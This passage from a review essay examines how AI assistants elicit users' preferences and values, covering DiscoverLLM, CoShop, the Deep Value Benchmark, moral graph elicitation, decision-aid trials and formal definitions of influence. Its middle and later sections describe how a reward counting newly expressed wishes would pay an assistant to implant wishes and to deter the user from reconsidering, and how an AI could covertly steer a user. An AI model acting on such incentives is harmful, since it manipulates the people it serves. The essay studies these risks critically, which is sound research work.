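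The invented cases come closest to helping with an undiscovered preference. A person who believes that theft is always wrong may find that she makes an exception for someone who is starving. Similarly, the assistant could ask Mara whether she would go if her partner could follow in a year. But the system could not answer participants' questions, so it could not explain anything. Participants also had to answer yes or no to every test case, even if they were still undecided, and GPT-4 was instructed to make its best guess when uncertain.

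Li and colleagues checked whether the questions had changed people's views. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering a model's questions with the share who did so after writing a description. The shares were similar, so they concluded that elicitation had not shifted preferences. This is good evidence against a large push in one direction, but it could miss a smaller one. In the moral task, 91 people answered questions and 30 wrote descriptions. On a case that divides people evenly, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about ten percentage points between groups of that size. The comparison would also miss changes that cancelled out, with some people moving towards yes and others towards no. Writing a description may also have changed the comparison group's views.

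### Rewarding each intent the user discovers

The models in that experiment received instructions but no training in how to help people find out what they want. Training needs a score for each reply, but nobody can directly see what a real person has just realised about herself. *DiscoverLLM* therefore uses a simulated user whose intents (requirements for the thing to be made) are written down in advance.

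To build this user, the researchers start from a finished work, such as a story. A language model lists the specific requirements that the story meets, makes them vaguer in several steps, and arranges the results in trees. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat". A typical work yields about 27 intents in five or six trees. The simulated user begins with only a few of the vaguest, and she can ask only for what she has discovered. After each reply, her set of discovered intents grows by this rule:

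$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{v \in R(I_t) : \phi(r_t, v) = 1\}$$

$I_t$ is the set of intents the user has discovered by turn *t*, and $R(I_t)$ contains the undiscovered intents immediately below them in the trees. The function φ equals 1 if the assistant's reply $r_t$ asks directly about the intent *v* or offers a draft that satisfies it. For example, if a user knows only that she wants a pet in her poem, asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't help her discover that she wants a cat, but asking whether she wants a cat or writing about one does.

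Options that are related to what the user wants, but don't match it, also help. Each intent starts as undiscovered and can become *emerging*, when the user can only hint at it, before it is discovered. The simulator gives each intent a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss counts for 0.25. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6 and the assistant offers a dog and a rabbit. They add up to 0.5, which is not enough, so the threshold falls to 0.1. Offering a hamster on the next turn is enough to make the intent emerge, and the user might say, "Maybe a different small animal?"

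The assistant earns one point for each new intent it discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply. In most of the training, the penalty was 0.001 for each token (a word or piece of a word) beyond 250. A 750-token reply that reveals two new intents therefore scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The researchers had two larger models reply at every turn, used the score to pick the better reply, and trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the results. They also trained one version of Qwen by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

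The tests covered stories, articles and simple drawings. Each model's score was the share of intents it brought out, among those that some but not all models brought out. On stories, the best version of Qwen scored 45.2%, against 39.0% for the same model with only an instruction to help users explore. Llama improved from 38.2% to 42.4% on stories but did not improve on articles, where users had to settle shared conventions first and the trained model varied those conventions too. Untrained Qwen almost always kept revising a single draft, while a version trained only to imitate good replies tended to offer new options without developing any. The most successful version alternated between offering options and building on the one the user chose.

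CollabLLM, an earlier model trained to ask clarifying questions, discovered fewer intents than untrained Llama on all three tasks. This is weaker evidence against such questions than it appears, because the simulated user follows a rule that prevents it from answering them. The result shows how much worse a model performs under that rule when it asks them anyway. Only studies of people can show whether real users are also unable to answer them.

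The researchers ran a study with 75 participants, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with trained Qwen, untrained Qwen or Qwen with the instruction. On average, participants rated the trained model higher for both the conversation and the finished writing, and spent less time with it. 84% rated the conversation with the trained model at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with the instruction. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave the trained model such a score than the untrained one.

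One participant said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". It may have found an intent she already had, or it may have suggested an idea that she then adopted. She might say the same in either case, since people in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. The researchers found a genuine reversal of preference, such as a switch from fantasy to realism, in only 4 of the 75 conversations. That supports their assumption that users keep the intents they discover, but users might equally keep an intent the assistant gave them, at least for the 15 minutes the study usually took.

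### Matching the move to what the person lacks

Offering options is not always enough either, as Mara's shares show. *Beyond expert users* proposes a user model, CoPref, that also includes explanations. It uses a distinction from the economics of consumer information between three kinds of product feature.

| Kind of feature | What the person needs to form a preference | Mara's job offer | What the assistant can do |
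|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Salary | Ask, show or explain |
| Experience | Options to look at | Neighbourhood | Show examples |
| Credence | Knowledge she lacks | Share scheme | Explain |

The simulated user starts with preferences about a few search features. Whenever the assistant refers to another feature in a way that suits its kind, the user gains a preference about it. A feature's kind depends on the person. Mara would need an explanation of the share scheme, but an accountant could answer a question about it immediately.

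To check the model, the researchers had 25 people imagine buying a sweater and asked each of them ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material. People could answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and request either examples or an explanation. Everyone requested help at least once, and 44% used both kinds. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

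The study makes a good case that clarifying questions are not enough, even for sweaters, and that people differ in where they need help. The 85% and 75% figures are weaker evidence that the help worked, because the researchers counted any written answer as a preference and, after giving help, offered only one alternative, "I don't care". Participants who were still unsure had to write something, leave the box empty or claim indifference. The researchers also didn't check whether answers stayed the same over time, or whether different examples would have led the same person to a different neckline.

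CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, has 300 simulated users who shop for clothes, films and books. Each user has a hidden target, which is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly. An assistant talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the two succeed if she picks the target. This scoring gives the assistant a reason to teach the user, because she may overlook the target if she doesn't know which features matter to her.

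No model succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target in 94.3% of cases when it received every preference at the start, but in only 27.6% when it had to draw them out, so most of its difficulty was in learning the preferences rather than in searching. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when asking could reveal every preference, but 27.7% of the time when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

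The researchers' instructions to the models described the three kinds of feature, but in a typical conversation none of the models gave any explanations. The models asked plenty of questions, though GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what users had already said. It also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, usually used all five turns and did better on films and books. When the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Assistants can therefore improve without becoming more capable, by mentioning features that the user hasn't thought of.

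Some of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark sorts features into kinds. A feature counts as search if it appeared in a customer's purchases much more often than the catalogue would predict, and a rare feature usually counts as credence. As a result, every simulated reader needs a technical explanation before she can prefer an author, which few real readers would need. The software that identified which features a question referred to was also right only 74% of the time.

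The study dates from June 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. No later CoShop scores seem to have appeared by early October. *ACCORD* came out in August but tested even older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Both sets of results are more useful for showing where assistants go wrong than for estimating how well current ones do.

CoPref also assumes that one explanation is enough. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, simulate a user who can learn a concept only if she understands the ones it depends on, and who learns less when a reply contains too much. They compared the simulation with 705 conversations in which people asked assistants about mathematics or specialist subjects. Where people's results clearly favoured one assistant or teaching style over another, the simulation's results favoured the same one 73–74% of the time, compared with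 50% for guessing. In the simulation, DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro served advanced users best. An assistant that explained shares, pensions and tax to Mara in a single message might therefore leave her no better able to judge the offer. It should find out what she already knows and start with whichever topic could affect her decision.

### Users with a hidden right answer

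The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* and *Beyond expert users* have undiscovered preferences, not unformed ones. The difference can be hard to see from outside. *DiscoverLLM* points out that its user may appear to construct her intents, since she mentions one only after the assistant has brought it up or come close.

Each benchmark takes its right answer from the outcome of one real process, which could have ended differently. The intent trees come from a finished story, but its writer might have finished a different one if a friend had commented on the first draft. The shopping targets come from what customers bought after seeing some products and not others. If one version of Mara moved and another stayed, *move* would be correct in a benchmark built from the first and wrong in one built from the second.

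A simulated user can change her mind during a conversation and still have a final request that was fixed before it began. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulates long conversations in which the user's intent changes from turn to turn. Its simulator uses a problem with a known answer as the final request, then constructs earlier intents that lead up to it. This makes the last reply easy to score.

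Simulated users also react differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models did not necessarily imitate people better. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a growing body of research finds that language models playing users are predictable and cooperative. The gains in *DiscoverLLM* held up when the researchers changed the language model behind the simulated user. But every version of the simulated user still had a hidden tree, so the test could not show whether the gains would hold without one.

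### What the reward would pay for with a real user

The hidden tree matters most for the reward. Leaving out the penalty for length, the points from each turn of a conversation add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(|I_{t+1}| - |I_t|\right) = |I_T| - |I_0|$$

This is the number of intents the user has at the end minus the number she had at the start. In the simulator, all her intents come from her tree. If the assistant suggests something outside the tree, she doesn't adopt it and the assistant gets no credit.

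A designer who wanted to use the same reward with Mara would have no tree to consult. The obvious substitute is to give the assistant a point for each new wish she expresses. If the assistant mentions a four-day week and she says she wants one, it earns a point for discovering a preference she already had. It might then describe a flat overlooking the harbour in the new city in such appealing detail that she says she wants that too. She had no such wish before and would have been just as happy to hear about a garden near her partner. The assistant would still earn another point, even though it had implanted this wish rather than discovered it.

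If a reply brings out *d* wishes Mara already had and implants *m* new ones, the assistant receives a reward of *d* + *m*, so it would do better to implant two wishes than to discover one. A conversation can also reach only a limited number of her undiscovered wishes, while the assistant can keep suggesting new ones. As the discoveries run out, more of the available reward would come from implanting.

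The same sum gives the assistant an incentive to keep her from reconsidering. It loses a point if she mentions a worry that leads her to drop a wish, and gains nothing if she says she would like to think until Thursday, even when waiting is sensible. *DiscoverLLM* did not train on real users' reactions, so the argument concerns what its reward would favour if someone applied it to them. Nobody has shown that an assistant trained this way would manipulate people. Rewards based on people's reactions can also create incentives to influence them in many other settings.

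Training only in the simulator avoids that incentive but gives the assistant no reason to offer a balanced set of options. A poem about a dog either has no effect on the simulated user or brings her closer to the cat in her tree, whereas a real person who reads it may decide she wants a dog. CoShop has the same limitation, because an explanation that praises one fabric and disparages another gives the simulated user the same preference as an even-handed one, as long as both mention the fabric.

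### The case for the simplification

There are good reasons to begin with users who have a hidden answer. A five-turn conversation in *DiscoverLLM*'s simulator costs about $0.19, including building the tree, and the simulator scores every reply. Asking real people after each reply what they had just realised would be slow, and the questions could affect what they wanted.

The simplification also makes failures informative. *Beyond expert users* points out that its simulated users are easier to work with than real ones, because they learn from a single example or explanation and never change their minds. An assistant that cannot help such a user find out what she wants is unlikely to do better with someone like Mara. We would learn less from a high score, because an assistant could earn one without learning to recognise when its suggestions had created the user's wish.

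Fixing the simulated user's preferences has an advantage in training, because the assistant can't increase its reward by giving the user new ones. If the user instead formed her preferences from whatever she heard, and the reward still counted new intents, the assistant would learn that persuading her was as good as helping her. Such a user might seem more realistic, but a designer who wanted one would first need a reward that distinguishes persuasion from help.

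For many everyday tasks, the distinction may not matter much. If an assistant suggests that someone set her story on a spaceship and she enjoys writing it, she has lost little and can easily start another. Mara can't undo a move as easily, and her partner has to live with her decision too. When the assistant shows her examples, it should draw them from both lives, such as an ordinary Tuesday in each city, and explain how it picked them. It should also ask what matters to her about the ones she reacts to, because a strong reaction to a harbour view may come more from the photograph than from a wish to live there.

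## Asking about the values behind choices

If the assistant asks Mara why the flat with the harbour view appeals to her, she might answer that it is ten minutes from the station, so her partner could visit every Friday. That reason applies to hundreds of flats she has not seen. It is also relevant to decisions they have not discussed, such as whether she should accept a job with Friday evening meetings.

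Values could be more useful to the assistant than choices because they tend to be steadier than answers about particular options. They can also guide decisions about options the person has not considered, while a ranking of two flats covers only those two.

Neither advantage is certain. Mara could say for thirty years that she values commitment but change her mind every month about what it requires. She could invent a value on the spot to explain a choice, as some people in the choice-blindness experiments invented reasons. Or she could sincerely hold a value that rarely affects what she does. Asking about values helps the assistant only if her answers predict her judgements about cases they did not discuss, and if she would have given much the same answers in a different conversation.

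### Inferring the value from the choices

An assistant that doesn't ask Mara about her values may struggle to infer them from her choices, because the same choices usually fit more than one explanation. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that mistook this coincidence for what she values would recommend only family doctors, instead of any doctor who explains things well.

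Their benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences and then breaks them. In each of its 400 patterns of choice, an imaginary user ranks one value above another. The eleven values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Schwartz's theory. One user, for instance, puts avoiding harm above correcting past errors. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 of this user's choices between AI tools. In every one, the tool that avoids harm also adapts to its user, while the tool that corrects errors always works the same way. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the styles are swapped, so that the tool that corrects errors adapts and the tool that avoids harm doesn't. It has generalised the value if it predicts that the user will pick the tool that avoids harm, and the surface preference for adaptive tools if it predicts the other.

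Nine models generalised the value in 30% of cases overall, and each scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving them forty examples helped no more than giving them five. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

The user's past choices fit both explanations equally well, so the 30% does not mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. In practice, the two explanations also rarely coincide perfectly, since the patient would sooner or later meet a family doctor who explained nothing. The 33% is more worrying because in that case the models were told which explanation to use. All nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so current ones may do better.

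The models seem to have had more trouble inferring a user's values than applying them. When the researchers stated the values, the models could match options to them. Asking Mara for her reason would supply what the models failed to infer. But the benchmark's users were designed to have values already, and Mara may arrive at hers only when the assistant asks.

### Interviews that produce value cards

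People asked "What are your values?" tend to reply with slogans or single words. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, therefore ask what a person pays attention to when she chooses. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the quiet reflects something she cherishes.

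The Moral Graph Elicitation process records each value on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to when she acts on it. Three people who all say they value honesty could get different cards, because one attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misread her, and the third to whether her words feel true to who she is.

In the trial, a chatbot running on GPT-4 asked people how an assistant like ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request. They could pick a request from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or a question about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021. The chatbot usually began by asking what they attend to when they make similar choices. If they replied with a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. If they got stuck, it could ask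 about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. Ninety-seven percent of participants reached a card, which they could edit until they were satisfied.

Suppose Mara tells such a chatbot that family comes first, and it asks when she last acted on that. She remembers turning down a project abroad while her partner's father was ill, because she did not want her partner to come home to an empty flat after each hospital visit. Her reason is more useful than the word "family" because it counts heavily against leaving during a crisis, but much less against leaving when her partner is well and has friends nearby.

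The second half of the process links the cards. In a given context, a new value is *wiser* than an old one if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers added a link. The cards and links together form the *moral graph*. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, so a value gains more from being judged wiser than a highly ranked value than from being judged wiser than a low-ranked one.

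Klingefjord and colleagues ran the trial with 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. People whose first message was ideological were as likely as others to say that their cards expressed what they cared about.

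These figures show that people liked the process, which matters if an AI developer wants the public to accept the values it uses, but they don't show that the cards describe values the participants already had. Participants had edited the cards until they were happy with them, so few were likely to reject them afterwards. Recognising a statement as one's own isn't strong evidence either, as the choice-blindness survey of moral opinions showed. A card could feel right because the person already held the value, because the interview led them to it, or because the card would suit almost anybody. Interviewing the same people a month later, with a different opening question, would help distinguish the first two explanations, and asking them to rate a stranger's card would help test the third.

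The trial included one test of whether values carry over to new cases. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two scenarios, and selected those they thought wise to apply. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise, but vague cards would produce the same result. The software had also picked cards close to the participant's own value, which made a poor fit less likely.

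The links depend on the stories, and GPT-4 had instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and call for more work on how much. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants a story in which someone moves from value A to value B, and the other half a story with the reverse move. If majorities approved of both, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' views of the values.

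### Defining a value through examples

Someone still has to decide how even a detailed card applies to a particular case. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment therefore has people judge cases as well as describe the value. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) first tested this method on respect. Participants watched a blue character move around a small grid of four orchards. It owned one orchard, and three grey characters owned the others. The blue character earned points for picking apples but none for collecting rubbish. Participants had to teach the system when the blue character's behaviour was respectful.

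The system first groups recorded episodes by similarity and shows the most typical one from each group, so that the participant sees a range of behaviour early on. She says whether each episode is respectful and explains why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a participant who seems to care whether the character stays in its own orchard. The system asks whether it also matters that the character picks up rubbish or steals apples. She replies to the guess and the suggestions, and can explain the first episodes again.

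Next, the language model reads the whole conversation and a text version of each new episode. It gives a probability $p_1$ that the participant would call the episode respectful and a probability $p_0$ that she would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 give an uncertainty of 0.96, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The system asks the participant to judge the episode with the highest uncertainty and adds her explanation to the conversation. The language model then serves as her personal reward function, returning 1 for any new episode if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. A designer could use these scores to train the blue character, though the researchers tested only how well the scores matched people's judgements.

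The researchers recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo for this study and nine for a second study about whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should stay on course or swerve. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of them to test each method. For respect, accuracy is the average of the scores on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing would give 50%.

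| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

People meant very different things by respect, which explains why pooling their labels did not help. Twelve features mattered to at least one participant, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person looked only at whether the character stayed in its own orchard. Others also considered whether it entered a neighbour's orchard while the owner was away, or whether the neighbour had trespassed first. Similarly, an assistant can't infer much about what Mara would consider disrespectful from the fact that she wants a relationship based on respect. She might think it disrespectful to accept the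 job, or even to apply for it, before telling her partner.

People agreed more about the car, where a simple network trained on 30 labels did much better than the dialogue. The dialogue is therefore most promising when people differ and have little time to label examples.

It is less clear that reflection caused the gains of 9 and 12 points. The two versions of the work report the same results but describe the model without reflection differently. According to the 2024 version, that model received only the explanations participants gave before reflecting, but according to the 2025 version, it also used the episodes chosen for their uncertainty. If the 2024 version is right, the full system had more examples to learn from as well as the reflection.

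The timing of the labels is a bigger problem for judging whether the system learned values that people already had. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise or clarify what they meant by respect. The full system had read those suggestions and the replies, so its higher accuracy might come from describing participants' original views better or from knowing which suggestions they had just adopted. Having participants label some of the test cases before the dialogue would show how many of their judgements changed.

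Blair and colleagues point out that reflection also helped in the car study, where only one of the nine participants revised earlier explanations and some reported following the same rules throughout. They conclude that reflection helps people communicate even when their views don't change. That may be right, but with nine participants, the confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 27 points.

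### Trials with patients

Medicine has far more evidence, because doctors often have to help people who don't know what they want. A man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and waiting without having thought about how he would weigh incontinence against a small risk of dying. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a decision like this, explains the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out which matter to him.

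Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 209 randomised trials of these aids with 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. They also reduced *decisional conflict*, a questionnaire measure of how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a choice. Scores for feeling uninformed fell by 10 points out of 100, and those for being unclear about one's own values fell by 8. Fewer patients left the decision to the clinician.

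Patients with an aid were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). For example, if 30% of patients did so under usual care, about 52% would with an aid. Cochrane's reviewers have moderate confidence in this result, which comes from 21 of the trials.

The 1.75 is harder to interpret than it looks. According to a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), most of these trials measured the match with a scale that combines a patient's knowledge, her attitude to an option and whether she took it up. If a woman favours a screening test and has it, her choice counts as a match only if she also knows enough about the test. An aid that only taught her the facts would therefore improve the result. Her attitude to the test is also closer to a preference than to a value, so the measure mostly records whether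 informed people did what they favoured.

Decision aids combine information with help in working out what matters, so these trials of whole aids cannot show what that help adds. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 43 trials, reported in 33 articles, that isolated the effect of explicit exercises such as rating the importance of each side effect, listing pros and cons, or talking through what matters. The control groups had no such exercise, or only a clear description of the options.

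The exercises reduced choices that went against people's stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). They also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The 4-point reduction is also modest, and 18 of the 43 trials used hypothetical decisions. Talking about values can also be upsetting. In one trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, open discussion improved communication about their future care but increased their distress.

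Feeling clearer about a decision and choosing in line with one's values are different outcomes. In a 2020 study by Witteman and others, people who imagined having colon cancer felt less conflict after rating what mattered to them, but their choices matched their stated values no better. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested an exercise that improved the match but did not make patients feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. An assistant therefore can't take Mara's relief at the end of a conversation as a sign that she has chosen in line with her values.

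### What it means for a choice to match

Witteman and colleagues define a match as a choice that agrees with the person's *stated* values. This definition is reasonable if she already held those values and the worksheet only helped her express them. If she formed them while filling it in, a match shows something different.

Suppose Mara fills in a worksheet that begins with career benefits. She rates her career 8 and her life with her partner 6, and takes the job. If the worksheet had begun with the relationship, she would have reversed the ratings and stayed. Her choice matches her stated values in both cases, even though the worksheet determined what she did. If every participant in a trial behaved like this, a trial that measured only that match would report complete success.

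Exercises can affect what people say they value. Witteman and colleagues describe a trial by Brenner and others with about 600 people considering colorectal cancer screening. One exercise changed which feature of a test people named as most important, and another led them to put more weight on reducing risk. Neither changed which test they preferred or whether they intended to have one. In this trial, the stated values were less stable than the preferences they were supposed to explain. "Most important feature" is a narrow kind of value, but decision aids usually ask about this kind.

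The same problem complicates advice about which exercise to use. Witteman and colleagues found the best matches between patients' values and choices with *multicriteria decision analysis*, in which the patient rates how much each outcome matters and a formula calculates how well each option fits the ratings. If surgery gets the highest score and the patient chooses it, her choice will match her ratings even if the ratings were poor. She may have understood her priorities better or just trusted the calculation.

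Researchers could record people's values before the exercise and compare the final choice with that record. If the two agree, the exercise did not create the match, but if they disagree, the result is ambiguous, because the patient may have learned that a side effect is worse than she thought, or the exercise may have pushed her. Randomly assigning people to different exercises would help. If two exercises give the same facts but lead people to state different values, and each group then chooses in line with the values it stated, the close match between values and choices shows only that people were consistent.

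Consistency is still useful. A patient who can say why she chose surgery can explain her choice to her family and notice if the reason stops applying. But her choice could be just as consistent with values that a badly designed worksheet had given her.

Low regret after a choice does not show that the choice fitted a person's values beforehand, because people tend to like an option more once they have chosen it. Cochrane's review found no difference in regret between people who used decision aids and those who received usual care, in 22 trials with 3,707 participants. This is reassuring about harm, but it also means that the better match between values and choices did not measurably reduce regret.

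A more demanding test is whether stated values predict judgements about a choice the exercise left out. If Mara says that Friday evenings with her partner matter more than her career, the assistant could later ask about a promotion at her current firm that would require travel every Friday. If she is tempted, her stated value may have been specific to the conversation about moving, or she may never have weighed it against a job in her own city. If she turns the promotion down for the same reason, the assistant has more reason to apply that value to other choices, though she may just be repeating her earlier answer.

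## How to tell learning a preference from shaping it

If a worksheet can give Mara the values she then cites as her reasons, a designer needs some way to tell whether an assistant has learned what she wants or has made her want it. The simplest way is to compare how her preferences develop with how they would have developed if the assistant had done nothing, which is called the *inaction baseline*. By this definition, the assistant has shaped her preferences if the two differ.

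### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this into a formal definition. They compare the system's policy π with a policy of always doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. At each moment the person evaluates things from some state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $\xi^{\theta}$ is the sequence of these states over time. The system influences her if

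$$P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Both sides of the comparison are probability distributions, because chance affects how anyone's preferences develop. If Mara had a 50% chance of coming to favour the move on her own and has a 70% chance after talking to the assistant, the assistant has influenced her, even if she ends up wanting to stay.

The definition works well for settled preferences. Mara refuses weekend work now, and she would still refuse it on Friday whether she spent the week talking to an assistant, to her sister or to nobody. So it hardly matters which of these counts as "nothing".

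When a person is undecided, an assistant's measured influence depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara would come to favour the move with a probability of 50% if she thought about it alone, 30% if she rang her sister, and 70% if she spent the evening on a property website. If the probability after talking to the assistant is 50%, the assistant made her more likely to favour moving compared with ringing her sister, less likely compared with browsing the website, and equally likely compared with thinking alone. She might also have formed no preference and let the deadline pass. In that case, any help that gets her to a preference changes her course, and the assistant can avoid shaping her only by not helping.

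Researchers who study social media have the same problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the absence of a recommender system could mean posts in random order, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. They add that the way people would change without the system may not be good, since some users would have become more polarised on their own. Comparing people with how they were at the start is no better, because people change anyway, often for good reasons such as reading the news. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and suggest that designers should be more cautious about influence where defining it is especially hard, as it is for Mara's decision.

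The definition can also miss influence, because it compares probabilities rather than individual outcomes. For example, suppose a model tracks only which city Mara favours. Without the assistant, she would favour whichever city had better weather on the day she visited it. After talking to the assistant, she would favour whichever had worse weather, because she has learned to distrust a sunny first impression. If each city is equally likely to have the better weather, her probability of favouring each one is 50% with or without the assistant. Under the definition, this counts as no influence, even though the assistant has reversed her preference in every case.

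A bigger objection is that good teaching also fails the test, because a worthwhile course often changes what its students prefer. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that choose the order of mathematics exercises. These systems have an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if they did not act on it. The inaction baseline detects influence, but we need something else to decide whether that influence is objectionable.

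The pattern of a person's preferences before and after a change is not enough to tell whether the influence behind it was desirable. In an example by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he wants more of them and would be unhappy to go back. They point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story, even if all the numbers that describe his preferences stay the same. For instance, Bob could be afraid of water, and the system could coax him into swimming lessons that he comes to love. The two stories differ in how the change comes about and in what Bob ends up wanting.

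### Three ways to change Mara's mind

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests of how a change in preference comes about. Three cases help compare them. In each, Mara ends up wanting to move when she otherwise would not have.

- **A teacher** runs her evening course in management. On the first night the teacher tells the class that she hopes to change how they think about responsibility, and then argues with them for a term. Mara comes out of it wanting to lead a team, which she can do only in the new job.
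- **A salesman** from a relocation firm earns a fee if Mara moves, and keeps quiet about it. He rings every evening, tells her she would be letting her family down by refusing the money, and invents a rival candidate who will accept the job by noon tomorrow.
- **A partner in thought**, here the AI assistant, gains nothing from either choice and tells Mara only true things. There are twenty considerations worth raising and it raises five. A different five would have led her to stay, though neither Mara nor the designers know that.

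Most people would approve of the teacher and object to the salesman, so a good test should distinguish between them. The assistant is the hard case and the closest to what designers are trying to build.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle calls their version of this view especially influential. The view has spread to AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user cannot see, and tries out an interface that discloses manipulative tactics.

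The teacher passes this test because she announced what she was doing. The salesman fails it because he hides his fee and Mara does not know that the rival candidate is made up. But he makes his nightly calls and appeals to guilt openly. Noggle objects to the view because we commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though people can hardly fail to notice them.

Defenders of the view reply that if Mara knows what the salesman is doing and cannot resist, he has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason that she could see. Either way, they argue, the decision is still hers in a way that it would not be if he had influenced her without her knowledge. That may be the right way to use the word "manipulation", but it doesn't help a designer much, because Mara would want an assistant that neither deceives nor nags her, whatever each is called.

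Whether the assistant passes depends on what has to be hidden for it to fail. Mara knows that it is talking to her about the job and could guess that it has left things out, but she doesn't know that the omissions decided the outcome. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a person can be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, but they find it unclear which of these should count. Disclosure would only partly solve the problem, because the assistant could tell Mara that it left out fifteen considerations and she still wouldn't be thinking about any of them.

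Covertness is also hard to measure. One could ask users whether they noticed a system changing their minds, but people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, and they may not know. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) concludes that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, since more of it means more manipulation on average, but that relying on it can backfire in particular cases. That seems right. Hiding something, such as a fee, is a reason for suspicion, but a system that hides nothing may still manipulate people.

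### Influence that goes around a person's reasoning

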